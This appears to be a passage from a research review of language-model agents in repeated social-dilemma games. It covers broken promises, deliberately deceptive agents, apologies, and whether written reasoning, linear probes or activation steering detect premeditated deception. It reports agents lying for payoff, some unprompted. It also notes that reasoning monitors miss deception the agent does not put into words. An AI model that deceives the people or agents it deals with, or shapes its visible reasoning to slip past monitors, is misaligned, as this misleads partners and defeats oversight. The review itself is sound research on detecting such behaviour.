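No model was reliable or unreliable in every game. The Claude agents kept every promise in the Weakest Link game, which fits the theory of self-committing promises. If everyone else chooses an effort of 5, a player earns 5 by doing the same and 4 by choosing 4, so a player who expects the others to keep their promises has no reason to break its own. The Claude agents earned the maximum of 5 in every round. The GPT-5.2 agents also kept most of their promises but earned an average of only 0.62, which suggests that they mostly announced very little effort.

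In the Volunteer's Dilemma, promises could make outcomes worse. In the first round, the Llama agents broke 98% of their announcements, and every agent in all 20 games received −5, which happens only when nobody volunteers, so nearly all of them must have promised to volunteer. An agent that believed the others' promises could expect to earn 1 by not volunteering. In later rounds, the average payoff was close to 0.

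Agents can also break commitments because they coordinate poorly. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) studied agents that negotiated repeatedly and found that they did worse than they could have even when they saw each other's private goals. It attributes the remaining gap to trouble forming joint plans, keeping commitments and carrying out agreements.

### How the rates changed over ten rounds

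Shi and colleagues describe four patterns over time. The percentages below are the shares of broken announcements.

| Pattern | Example | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays high | GPT-5.2, Diner's Dilemma | 90% | 97% | 100% | 92% |
| Falls quickly | Claude, Public Goods | 100% | 17% | 6% | 8% |
| Falls gradually | Claude, Tragedy of the Commons | 95% | 76% | 48% | 41% |
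| Rises | GPT-5.2, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% | 19% | 36% | 33% |

One exception is Llama's rate in the Volunteer's Dilemma, which dropped from 98% to 41% after the first round and then rose to 70%.

An agent can stop breaking promises by changing what it does or what it says. Payoffs in the Public Goods game help show which happened. The shared pool grows by half, so the average payoff is 5 plus half the average contribution. Claude's average payoff rose from 5.00 in the first round to 6.07 in the last, so its average contribution rose from zero to about 2.1 tokens. GPT-5.2 also broke few promises by the end, but mainly because it had stopped promising to contribute. Its average payoff was then 5.03, which means its agents contributed almost nothing.

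Claude also changed its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma. It broke all of them in the first round and only 6% in the second, but its average payoff stayed at 2.00, the payoff when everyone orders the expensive dish.

The quick improvements may come from experience with the other agents, as Shi and colleagues suggest, or from what the prompts told the agents. The printed instructions describe a single round and do not mention later ones, so an agent in the first round had no stated reason to protect its reputation. From the second round on, the prompt included trust ratings, which showed the agent that it had met these players before. None of the prompts gave the number of rounds, so the experiment does not test how agents behave when they know the game is about to end.

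### Two opposite ways to break a promise

GPT-5.2 and Llama broke their promises about equally often in the Diner's Dilemma but behaved in opposite ways, as GPT-5 and DeepSeek did in the one-shot test.

| Orders | Payoff from the expensive dish | Payoff from the cheap dish |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone orders cheap | – | 3.00 |
| One orders expensive | 6.80 | 1.80 |
| Four order expensive | 3.20 | −1.80 |
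| Everyone orders expensive | 2.00 | – |

A diner who orders the expensive dish instead of the cheap one always earns 3.80 more and lowers each other diner's earnings by 1.20. GPT-5.2 agents typically announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, so each earned 2.00. Llama agents typically announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, and they averaged 2.99. By the one-shot study's definitions, GPT-5.2's broken promises count as selfish and Llama's as altruistic.

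A Llama agent has nothing obvious to gain from its false announcement. The expensive dish is each diner's best choice whatever the others order, so the announcement gives a selfish listener no reason to act differently. Nearly all of Llama's private plans already contained the mismatch between announcement and order, so it was not a slip.

The trust ratings did not distinguish the two kinds of behavior. Llama agents rated one another 1.07 out of 5 on average, slightly below the 1.17 that GPT-5.2 agents gave one another, even though the Llama agents were treating each other well. The lowest rating meant that a player "will definitely defect/lie", so it combined defecting and lying, which did not always go together in this game.

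### When different models play together

Shi and colleagues also grouped one agent with four agents that used another model. The largest losses for one side came in the Diner's Dilemma. The table gives average payoffs when the lone agent announced first.

| Lone agent | Other four agents | Lone agent's payoff | Payoff of each other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
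| GPT-5.2 | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Claude | GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to how the models interpret announcements. They argue that Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and orders the cheap dish when the others announce that they will, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk and order the expensive dish regardless. Llama then pays for part of their meals. The gaps appeared in the first round and did not close. When Llama announced last, after receiving everyone else's announcements, it earned even less, 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

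The published figures only partly support this explanation. The group's total payoff is 10 plus the number of cheap dishes ordered, so the payoffs in the first two rows imply about 0.3 cheap dishes per round in the GPT-5.2 groups and 0.5 in the Claude groups. They are consistent with Llama ordering nearly all of these dishes. Llama thus seems to have ordered cheaply more often with the Claude agents, whose reported deception rate was 14%, than with the GPT-5.2 agents, whose rate was 79%. If false promises had caused Llama to order cheaply, it should have done so more often in the groups where the others lied more. Claude mostly announced the expensive dish truthfully, and Llama still ordered the cheap one about half the time. Llama's tendency to order cheaply, which was even stronger in all-Llama groups, may explain as much as any trust in what the others announced.

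Shi and colleagues also measured how often one agent's action matched another's announcement. In these Claude groups, Llama's actions matched Claude's announcements 55% of the time, while Claude's matched Llama's 80% of the time. The explanation predicts the reverse. But this measure can't show whether the explanation is right, because an agent that always orders the expensive dish will match every announcement of that dish, even if the messages don't affect its choice.

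With two Llama agents among three GPT-5.2 agents, the reported gap was reversed, and Llama averaged 4.38 while GPT-5.2 averaged 1.53. In the El Farol Bar game, a lone Claude agent earned 7.40 among four Llama agents, which earned an average of 0.04. But the Llama agents nearly always stayed home, so Claude could go to the empty bar without lowering their payoffs. A large gap in payoffs therefore doesn't always mean that one agent is exploiting the others.

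Claude and GPT-5.2 earned the same when they played together because both ordered the expensive dish. Shi and colleagues report that both falsely announced the cheap dish about 90% of the time in the first round but had switched to honest announcements by the fourth. Trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, even though both models kept ordering the expensive dish. This switch to honesty did not happen in every mix of models. GPT-5.2 agents playing with one Claude agent still had a deception rate of 66% over the ten rounds.

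The results suggest, as Shi and colleagues also conclude, that how a model behaves among copies of itself is a poor guide to how it will fare with other models. The results do not establish that this is because models read promises differently.

### Messages as repair after errors

Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied the effect of messages when a harmful action may have been an accident. Two Gemma agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma from the running example. The prompt gave a 70% chance of another round, above the 50% needed for a simple trigger strategy to sustain cooperation when nobody makes errors. The program had a 10% chance of reversing the action an agent had chosen, so a player who saw a defection could not know whether the partner had intended it.

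The agents came in three types. Neutral agents pursued their own payoff, benevolent agents also cared about their partner's payoff and did not intend to deceive, and deceptive agents were allowed to mislead. Each combination of types played 15 games with messages and 15 without.

| Agent | Broken promises to cooperate | Information about the next action |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.1% | 0.49 bits |
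| Benevolent | 0% | 0.50 bits |
| Deceptive | 84% | 0.02 bits |

The third column shows mutual information conditional on the actions just carried out. The instructions raised the possibility of deception, so the 84% does not measure how often Gemma lies unprompted. The low rate for neutral agents is more informative, but it isn't comparable with Shi and colleagues' rates, because a neutral Gemma agent already knew its action when it wrote its message and could report it.

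Messages made neutral agents more forgiving. After both players had defected, a neutral agent returned to cooperation 9% of the time without messages and 22% with them. In one silent game between neutral agents, one agent defected in round 6 to test its partner. The two then retaliated out of step, one returning to cooperation just as the other punished it, and by round 20 they had settled into permanent defection. In a game between neutral agents with messages, both defected in rounds 16 and 17, but one wrote "I hope we can both cooperate moving forward", and both cooperated again in round 18. S# solves the same problem by announcing that a punishment is over, but its programmers had to build in those announcements.

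#### Apologies

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better behavior follows an apology in larger models. Two agents using the same model were given a prompt describing the outcome of a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each decided whether to apologize. They then read each other's decisions and messages, and each chose an action for the next round.

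The table covers cases in which an agent had defected against a cooperating partner and then apologized.

| Model | The agent that apologized cooperated | Its partner cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

When Gemini or GPT-5.5 apologized, it reliably cooperated, but its partner, a copy of the same model, often defected anyway. Claude cooperated only 41% of the time when it did not apologize, so its apologies helped predict what it would do.

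After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated less often when it had apologized (49% of the time) than when it had not (94%). It also apologized when only its partner had defected. In all 30 such trials without further history, both agents apologized and then defected.

In a second experiment, an agent that apologized could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. After a single defection, apologies with this compensation were followed by mutual cooperation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but not for Claude and Mistral.

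The agents chose when to apologize, so these comparisons do not show that apologizing changed anyone's behavior. Ufeoshi and colleagues also invented the earlier round, and each test ended after one further action. The experiment shows what models do when a prompt describes a damaged relationship, but not whether they can repair one over many rounds.

### Why deceivers lose in pairs and gain in groups

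In the two-player game, deception did not pay. The table gives each type's average points per round in Tirapongprasert and colleagues' experiment.

| Agent | Against a neutral partner | Against a benevolent partner | Against a deceptive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.84 | 1.55 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.90 | 1.68 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.63 | 1.45 |

A deceptive agent earned slightly more than its neutral partner (1.69 against 1.55), but less than an honest agent would have earned with the same partner. Its partners stopped cooperating, and its reassuring messages did not persuade them to start again. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also simulated a population in which types with higher payoffs spread. Deceivers could sometimes take over when agents could not send messages, but they died out when agents could, and benevolent agents usually prevailed.

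The second game had the opposite result. Four agents shared a supply of apples, and each chose every round between harvesting apples and cleaning up waste. Harvesters split the available apples equally, while cleaners got nothing. Too much waste reduced the harvest. Waste grew by 8 units per round and each cleaner removed 4, so the group needed two cleaners to keep it from growing.

| Group | Messages | Deceiver's payoff per round | Payoff of each other agent |
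|---|---|---|---|
| 1 deceptive, 3 benevolent | No | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| 1 deceptive, 3 benevolent | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| 1 deceptive, 3 neutral | No | 3.92 | 2.03 |
| 1 deceptive, 3 neutral | Yes | 7.87 | 1.21 |

Messages more than tripled the deceiver's lead over the others. Deceptive agents had pledged to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. The other agents responded by cleaning more. If the deceiver always harvests, the other three must each clean two-thirds of the time to provide two cleaners per round. They cleaned 62–63% of the time without messages and 71–78% with messages, which was more than the group needed.

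Tirapongprasert and colleagues point to two differences between the games. A victim in the Prisoner's Dilemma can stop cooperating with the one partner who lied, but an agent that stops cleaning in the apple game hurts the whole group, and nobody can exclude the deceiver from the harvest. Blame is also less direct when a false promise goes to a group.

The other agents could have identified the deceiver, however, because the prompt listed what each agent had done in earlier rounds. They could also have harvested more often, which would have reduced the deceiver's share. Their failure to respond may therefore be partly due to the limits of a 12-billion-parameter model, as well as to the rules of the game.

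Messages did not help honest groups in this game either. In a group of three neutral agents and one benevolent agent, the total payoff fell from 9.38 without messages to 8.38 with them because the agents coordinated on too much cleaning and left apples unpicked.

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), public messages raised average cooperation in groups of language models from 59% to 92%. Grok's cooperation rose from 4.5% to 95%, but Qwen's reached only 62% even with every channel open, and Qwen sometimes lied while defecting. When agents could send only private messages, average cooperation was 70%, and Gemini cooperated less than it did without messages (31.5% compared with 55.5%).

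### Steadier behavior is not the same as honesty

Lorè and colleagues had pairs of agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games with two actions, labeled A and B. The prompts presented each game in six ways, for example as a business rivalry or a friendship. Half of the 19,200 pairs could exchange one short message before each round. The researchers counted how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next, but did not measure whether messages were true.

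Messages cut the average rate of switching from 63.8% to 18.9%, but most of the reduction came from two of the four models.

| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% |

An agent that picked its action at random each round, with fixed probabilities, would switch at most half the time. Qwen and Granite switched more often than that, so they were alternating systematically. They did so even in a game called Harmony, where A gives a higher payoff than B whatever the partner does. Both agents usually chose A in the same round and B in the next, so they weren't taking turns. Messages therefore removed an odd behavior of these small models, and larger models may not have it.

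Play became significantly steadier with messages in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and presentation, and less steady in five. All five involved Falcon or Gemma, in games presented as a friendship or as teamwork.

#### Why text can steady an agent

Suppose that an agent chooses A with probability *p* in one round and *q* in the next. If the two choices are independent, the chance that they differ is

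*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*

With *p* = *q* = 0.6, the chance that the agent's action changes between rounds is 48%. With *p* = *q* = 0.9, it is 18%, because the agent has a clearer preference. With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, it is 82%. A message can therefore make an agent's actions more consistent by strengthening its preference within a round or by keeping that preference stable between rounds.

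To find out what in a message has this effect, Lorè and colleagues took decisions from recorded games and changed only the text just before the action. The table shows by how many percentage points each text reduced the expected rate of switching, compared with no text. Negative numbers mean more switching.

| Text before the action | Qwen | Falcon | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real message | 12.94 | 4.40 | −0.75 |
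| The agent's own message, shown as the partner's | 13.13 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated sentences, shown as unrelated text | 7.39 | 4.82 | 2.42 |
| The same unrelated sentences, shown as the partner's | −8.19 | −0.52 | −10.92 |

The unrelated sentences, such as "The sky is blue" and "Seven is odd", steadied Falcon about as much as the partner's message did, so the effect did not depend on anything the partner had communicated. For Qwen, they had more than half the effect of a real message, mostly by strengthening its preference within the round. The real message also made that preference shift less between rounds. When the unrelated sentences appeared as the partner's message, all the models became less steady, perhaps because an irrelevant reply is confusing in a negotiation.

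Granite's result suggests that writing messages may affect an agent's choices, as well as reading them. The partner's latest message had almost no steadying effect on Granite's play, yet over whole games messages reduced its switching by 73.5 percentage points. Each agent's conversation history included its own earlier messages and a record of play that had become steadier alongside them. Lorè and colleagues suggest that an agent may anchor its later choices to text it has written itself, but they did not separate this from the other effects of a longer history.

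An agent can act consistently without being truthful. GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive dish in every round of the Diner's Dilemma but usually announced the cheap one, so nearly all its announcements were false. A truthful agent may also switch actions often, for example if it copies its partner's last move and announces this accurately. Lorè and colleagues also instructed agents not to reveal their choice of action, so most messages contained no promise to check.

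Messages made the agents more cooperative as well as steadier. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the share of cooperative actions rose from 58.6% to 82.1%, and the average payoff rose from 2.34 to 2.74. But Lorè and colleagues always labelled cooperation as action A and listed it first in the instructions, so some of this increase may reflect a preference for the first option.

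## Whether a model's reasoning and internal states reveal a coming broken promise

When an agent says it will order the cheap dish and then orders the expensive one, the other diners see the same broken promise whatever caused it. The agent may have planned the mismatch before it spoke, changed its mind afterwards, or ordered without considering what it had said. Prevention depends on the cause. If the agent planned the mismatch, someone who can read its private plan could spot it before the others order. If the agent changed its mind, its announcement was sincere, and the other diners need a correction. If the agent ignored its announcement, searching its reasoning for signs of deceit will turn up nothing, and reminding it of the promise might work better.

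Researchers can look up S#'s plan directly. For a language model, they have to rely on text the model writes about its decision or on the numbers inside the network, and both are harder to interpret.

### Explanations that leave out the promise

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements and asked each model for its action and "brief reasoning". They then had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises for awareness that the action broke the promise.

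| Score | What the reasoning contains | Share of broken promises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No mention of the announcement | 49.6% |
| 2 | The announcement, but not the deviation from it | 4.3% |
| 3 | The change, in neutral words such as "reconsidering" | 29.8% |
| 4 | Explicit words such as "lie" or "break promise" | 4.7% |
| 5 | Strategic points, such as that nobody can observe the choice or that others may deviate too | 11.5% |

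Shi and colleagues conclude that models mostly break promises without expressing awareness of it, and that this looks more like unreflective pursuit of payoffs than deliberate deception. This conclusion depends on whether a score of 3, which means neutral acknowledgment, counts as awareness. If it does, 54% of the explanations lack awareness, and such explanations are a majority for only four of the nine models. The models also differed widely, with Qwen3-235B leaving out the announcement in 19% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 83%.

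A model's failure to mention a promise in its explanation is weak evidence that it overlooked the promise. The prompt had just stated the announcement, and a model that has to explain briefly why it caught five fish can mention only the payoff. Shi and colleagues add that some companies, including OpenAI, filter their models' reasoning before releasing it.

A model can also invent an explanation. In one fishing game, researchers assigned Claude Sonnet 4.5 an announcement of 0 fish, but it caught 5. It wrote, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more", which can't be why the announcement was made, since the researchers chose it. The example received the highest score, 5, so even that score can reflect an explanation the model made up to fit its prompt.

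### Deviations already in the plan

*When Agents Lie* seems to point the other way. There, Shi and colleagues used the agents' private plans to calculate the premeditation rate, the share of broken promises that agents had planned in advance. The table gives these rates, calculated from the published results, for groups of five agents using the same model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
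|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 99.9% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Public Goods | 92.2% | 91.9% | 94.6% |
| Weakest Link | 75.8% | No broken promises | 75.2% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 54.2% | 89.2% | 27.7% |
| El Farol Bar | 32.3% | 73.8% | 100% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4.5% | 44.4% | 87.1% |

Over all the groups in the table, agents had planned about 79% of their broken promises. The rate exceeded 90% in the three cases where agents broke the most promises: GPT-5.2 and Llama in the Diner's Dilemma, and Llama in the bar game.

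The rates were above 90% for every model in the Diner's Dilemma and the Public Goods game. In both, one choice gives an agent the highest payoff whatever the other agents do, so nothing it hears after planning gives it a selfish reason to choose differently. In the other four games, the best action depends on what the other agents do, so their announcements can lead an agent to change its plan.

This may explain the main exception, GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma. An agent that plans to volunteer and says so may then hear another agent promise the same. If it believes that promise, it gains by withdrawing. Shi and colleagues also describe these deviations as reactive. In another 18.4% of cases in this game, GPT-5.2 announced an action it did not plan to take and then took it, keeping a promise it had made insincerely.

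### How both results can be true

The two experiments gave the models different opportunities to plan. A model with an assigned announcement first saw it when choosing an action, so it couldn't have planned to make a false promise. In the ten-round experiment, the planning prompt asked what the agent would do, what it would say publicly, and how it would react to the other announcements. Asking about words and actions separately may suggest to the model that they can differ.

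The program also showed the plan to the agent again when the agent wrote its announcement and when it chose its final action. A written intention to deviate may therefore have helped cause the deviation.

The measures also differ, since the awareness score depends on how an agent words its explanation, while the premeditation rate compares the action it planned with the one it announced. An agent that plans to order the expensive dish but announces the cheap one counts as having premeditated its broken promise, even if it never mentions the mismatch. To separate these explanations, researchers could have the same models write their own announcements with and without a planning stage, and apply both measures in each case.

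The topics of models' private reasoning also depend on whether they can communicate. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) used recurring phrases to sort agents' private reasoning by main theme. Trust or signaling was the main theme in 5.1% of entries in the standard version of the games and 14.0% when agents could send messages. Even with messaging, most entries were mainly about something else, so a monitor that looked only for talk of trust would have little evidence to use.

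In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) chose to classify agents' behavior only from their messages and actions, even though each agent also wrote private thoughts. In their game, four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms have food, one deducts points, and only one agent knows which room is dangerous. The researchers point out that the private thoughts are text written on request, not the model's own chain of thought, and that monitoring such text misses any deception the model doesn't put into words.

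The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of the 392 standard games, although no prompt told it to deceive. That figure includes games in which it kept silent about the danger. The behavior closest to a broken promise, offering to take the dangerous room and then choosing differently, was the main form of deception in only three games.

### What a linear probe measures

Researchers can also look for evidence in the network itself. A language model processes text through a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token, which is a word or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation *h* by a weight *w* and adds the results to a constant *b*:

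score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *wₙhₙ* + *b*

Researchers fit a probe's weights to labeled examples, then test the probe on new ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that Bürger and colleagues trained on true and false statements. The probe could distinguish the two using activations from the early to middle layers, which suggests that a model can give a wrong answer even when its activations contain information about the right one.

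A common measure of a probe's success is the AUC, the probability that a random example from one group scores higher than a random example from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the scores separate the groups perfectly.

A probe for deception can work only if honest and deceptive cases differ inside the model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the easiest case as a model with an internal feature that is active whenever the model deceives. The opposite extreme is a model that is just a huge table of stored answers. An observer might call some of the answers deceptive, but a detector could identify them only by using what the observer already knew.

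### A perfect score for Gemma

Tirapongprasert and colleagues trained a probe on the deceptive agents in their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They examined 1,261 rounds in which a deceptive agent promised to cooperate but its final action was to defect. The agent had chosen to defect in 1,236 of these rounds. In the other 25, it had chosen to cooperate, but the program's random errors reversed its action. The probe used activations from layer 32 of 48, taken as the agent declared its choice, before any error occurred.

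| Information given to the classifier | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 1.00 | – |
| Facts from the game, such as earlier actions and the round number | 0.76 | 0.67–0.89 |
| The agent's message | 0.65 | 0.51–0.77 |
| The agent's written reasoning | 0.50 | 0.36–0.65 |

Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that the activations contained a deceptive intention that the written reasoning did not reveal. When they shuffled the labels, the probe's AUC fell to 0.39, which is evidence that the perfect score did not come from a flaw in how they split the data.

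However, the perfect score has a simpler explanation. The probe could have separated the two groups of rounds by the agent's chosen action alone, without detecting deception. The agent defected in one group and cooperated in the other, and the researchers recorded the activations just as it declared that choice, when the network must contain information about which word comes next. The agent wrote its message after choosing, so the false promise did not yet exist at that point. Anyone with access to the program could also have read the chosen action directly from the agent's output.

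A stricter test would compare rounds in which an agent defected and admitted it with rounds in which it defected and promised to cooperate. The two groups would then differ only in the honesty of the message.

The result for written reasoning is also weaker than it looks. The classifier counted single words and pairs of words, so it couldn't follow an argument as a person or another language model could. The smaller group had only 25 rounds, so the confidence interval doesn't rule out a modest signal. These agents had permission to deceive, so neither result shows whether an agent that starts lying without permission would leave the same traces.

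Even a probe with a very high AUC can miss many cases. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed records of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used that model's activations to detect falsified information. The probe had an AUC of 0.979, but when it was set to raise false alarms on only 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the records with falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. With Gemma's perfect score, this problem doesn't arise within the sample, but 25 examples are too few to show that the score would hold up elsewhere. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained separate probes for different types of deception in conversation, and leaves open whether they would work on agents that plan over several steps.

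### Removing a direction from the network

A probe can show that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might recover the round number from the activations of an agent that ignores the round number when choosing an action. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers can change the activations and see whether the model's behavior changes.

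Lorè and colleagues did this with Qwen and Falcon in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They first showed each model two standard messages from its partner. In one, the partner said it would pursue the mutually beneficial outcome, and in the other, it said it would prioritize its own score. The researchers averaged the activations for each message, balancing cases where the partner had just cooperated with cases where it had just defected. They then took the difference between the two averages and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction *d* in activation space.

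They then removed this direction whenever an agent chose an action:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*) *d*

If the activations were just two numbers, *h* = (3, 4), removing the part along the direction *d* = (1, 0) would leave (0, 4).

Lorè and colleagues left message writing unchanged. They replayed whole games because an altered action changes the history that both players see afterwards. For each layer they tested, they compared 60 altered games with 60 normal games with the same settings and random seed. The table shows how much the removal raised the rate at which agents switched actions between rounds.

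| Layer (of 28) | Qwen, percentage points | Falcon, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.6 | −5.0 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 58.1 |
| 22 | 64.0 | 52.0 |
| 24 | 36.5 | 13.3 |
| 26 | −3.4 | 30.6 |
| 28 | 7.6 | 1.9 |

For both models, the increase was statistically significant at layers 20, 22 and 24. Falcon also switched significantly more after removal at layer 26. Neither model did so at any tested layer up to 18. At layer 22, Qwen's switching rose from 6% to 70%, not far below its 85% in Prisoner's Dilemmas without messages. Its choices in each round remained confident, so the change made it alternate between actions instead of choosing at random.

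This is better evidence than a probe could give that the models use something in these layers to keep their actions steady, but it is less clear what they use. The two messages differ in the action they favor as well as in their meaning, so the direction may partly represent a leaning toward one action. Removing any direction from a late layer might also disturb play, and Lorè and colleagues did not remove random directions for comparison, so the removal test does not show that this direction is special. In a separate test, they added directions instead of removing them, and the message direction had a larger and more consistent effect on the model's choice than random directions of equal size from about layer 18 onward.

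The outcome was also switching, not broken promises, because few of these agents' messages contained a promise.

Casey and colleagues came closer to a causal test of honesty. They used Qwen3.6-27B as the informed agent and shifted its activations toward values typical of honest answers. Deception fell to 0% of games, compared with 6% for a version of the model trained for honesty, a difference of only three games out of 49 per condition. The result shows that changing activations can make an agent more honest, but not that the model itself uses the added direction when deciding whether to deceive. Because silence counted as deception, the shift may also have worked partly by making the agent more willing to share what it knew, which would not necessarily make it keep its promises.

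## What people understand of an agent's messages

A person who plays with an agent usually can't look up its plan or examine its activations. They have to judge its messages from the wording and from what the agent has done so far. Researchers can test how well people do this in three ways:

- They can ask people whether the agent's intentions were clear.
- They can have people predict the agent's next action and check the predictions.
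- They can have people judge whether each message is true and check the judgments against what the agent does.

A person can do well on one test of understanding and badly on another. Suppose an agent promises to cooperate before every round of a Prisoner's Dilemma and keeps that promise 80% of the time. Someone who believes every promise will predict 80% of the agent's actions correctly and may well call its intentions clear, but will not recognize any of the false promises.

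### How clear people found S#

The S# studies used the first test. In the final study, after games with messages, participants rated how intelligent their partner was, how clear its intentions were and how useful the communication was, each on a five-point scale. They also judged whether the partner was human. *Cooperating with machines* reports no significant difference between S# and human partners on any of these questions.

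A small study can easily miss a real difference, so this does not show that S# was as clear as a person. If there were 36 ratings of each kind of partner, with a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be √(1/36 + 1/36), or about 0.24. Even if the two averages were identical, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.46 to +0.46, so one kind of partner could be almost half a point clearer than the other. With 36 judgments of each kind of partner, about half of them "human", the interval for the difference would extend 23 percentage points either way. To support a claim of equality, researchers would have to choose beforehand a range of differences small enough to ignore, then show that the whole interval lies within it.

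Human partners were also a modest standard for comparison. Many of them broke their verbal commitments, so a participant could find S# as clear as a person and still find its intentions hard to understand. Participants gave their ratings after the game, and those who had earned a lot may have remembered their partner's intentions as clearer than they seemed at the time. Whether people thought S# was human is little evidence of whether they understood it, because people also misread one another.

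### S# without explanations

The second study by Oudah and colleagues is more informative because it varied what S# could explain. Forty-eight people at Brigham Young University each played four 50-round games, each with a different version of S#. One was the full S# with the friendly wording. The other three, one friendly, one rude and one silent, could not propose plans, warn of a punishment or respond to proposals.

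| Event | Full S#, friendly wording | Friendly S# without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts a new plan | "Let's always play" [joint action] | Does not name the plan |
| Encourages cooperation | "if we can agree, we'll both benefit." | "let's find something we can agree on." |
| Rejects an unfair proposal | "a fairer proposal would work to your benefit." | Silence |
| Is about to punish | "a small penalty for u starting in the next round." | Silence |
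| Has punished | "I'm really sorry I had to do that." | "I'm very sorry." |

The friendly version without explanations apologized for punishments it had never announced. Its partner could tell that it was apologizing, but not what had provoked the punishment or how to avoid another.

Participants rated how well they had understood their partner's intentions, and the full S# scored higher than each of the other versions (*p* < 0.001 for each). It also got more cooperation from people, earned more and received better character ratings. People found it more trustworthy and likable than any other version.

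The evidence that people were keener to play with the full S# again is weaker. In the paper's main text, the full S# scores higher than all three other versions on a measure that combines participants' wish to play again with their choice of a favorite partner. In the supplement's more detailed analysis, only the difference from the rude version is significant.

Without explanations, friendly talk did no better than silence on any of the four main measures of influence and liking. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, people rated the friendly version as less selfish (*p* = 0.042) and more cooperative (*p* = 0.038) than the silent one, but with so many ratings and games, a few differences could arise by chance. Only 12 people played each version in each game, so the study could also have missed a modest benefit of politeness. The rude version still had worse character ratings than both the friendly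 and the silent ones.

The three reduced versions lost the ability to state plans and the ability to understand proposals at the same time, so the study can't show how much each mattered. Results from Whiting and colleagues' robot, which always listened, suggest stating plans helps on its own. Participants only reported how well they understood S#, and nobody asked them to predict its next move. But they cooperated more with the version they found clearest, which is better evidence of understanding than the ratings alone.

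### When people know the partner is a machine

In these studies, people didn't know whether they were playing with a person or a program. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, tested what happens when people think they know. They recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with a person or a bot, and misinformed some of them about which it was.

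| Actual partner | Participants who heard "human" | Participants who heard "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 170 | 180 |
| Bot | 160 | 188 |

The bot was the silent S++, and the article describes no way for the players to talk. Participants could therefore judge their partner only by the label and the partner's actions.

People cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot. The label had no significant effect in the first round, but it did in the second and third, even when the partner's earlier actions had been the same.

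Overall, people cooperated in 46% of rounds with S++ and 41% with other people. S++ had this advantage only when it passed as human, because people cooperated with it less when they knew it was an AI.

S++ also adjusted to its more wary partners. Its aspiration level started at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and fell further when people knew they were playing with a bot than when they didn't. A lower level makes S++ less likely to seek mutual cooperation, so telling people this may have reduced cooperation by changing the algorithm's behavior as well as people's attitudes.

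Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tried to correct the bias by telling another 190 people that their partner was a bot and that people do better if they treat it like a human. These participants behaved essentially the same as those told only that it was a bot. S#'s messages would have given them information about what the bot planned to do, but the advice did not.

People may also cooperate less with machines even when they understand them. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites work by Karpus and colleagues, who found that people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a person but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Clearer messages might not change the behavior of someone who already expects the machine to cooperate and plans to exploit it.

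### Free conversation with a language model

Anwar and Georgalos let people talk in their own words with a partner they knew was an AI. In their laboratory experiment, 234 people each played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, most of them with GPT-5.2. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other player got nothing. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 35%.

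Some participants could not chat, some chatted only before the first round of each game, and others chatted before every round. A fourth group chatted before every round with another person.

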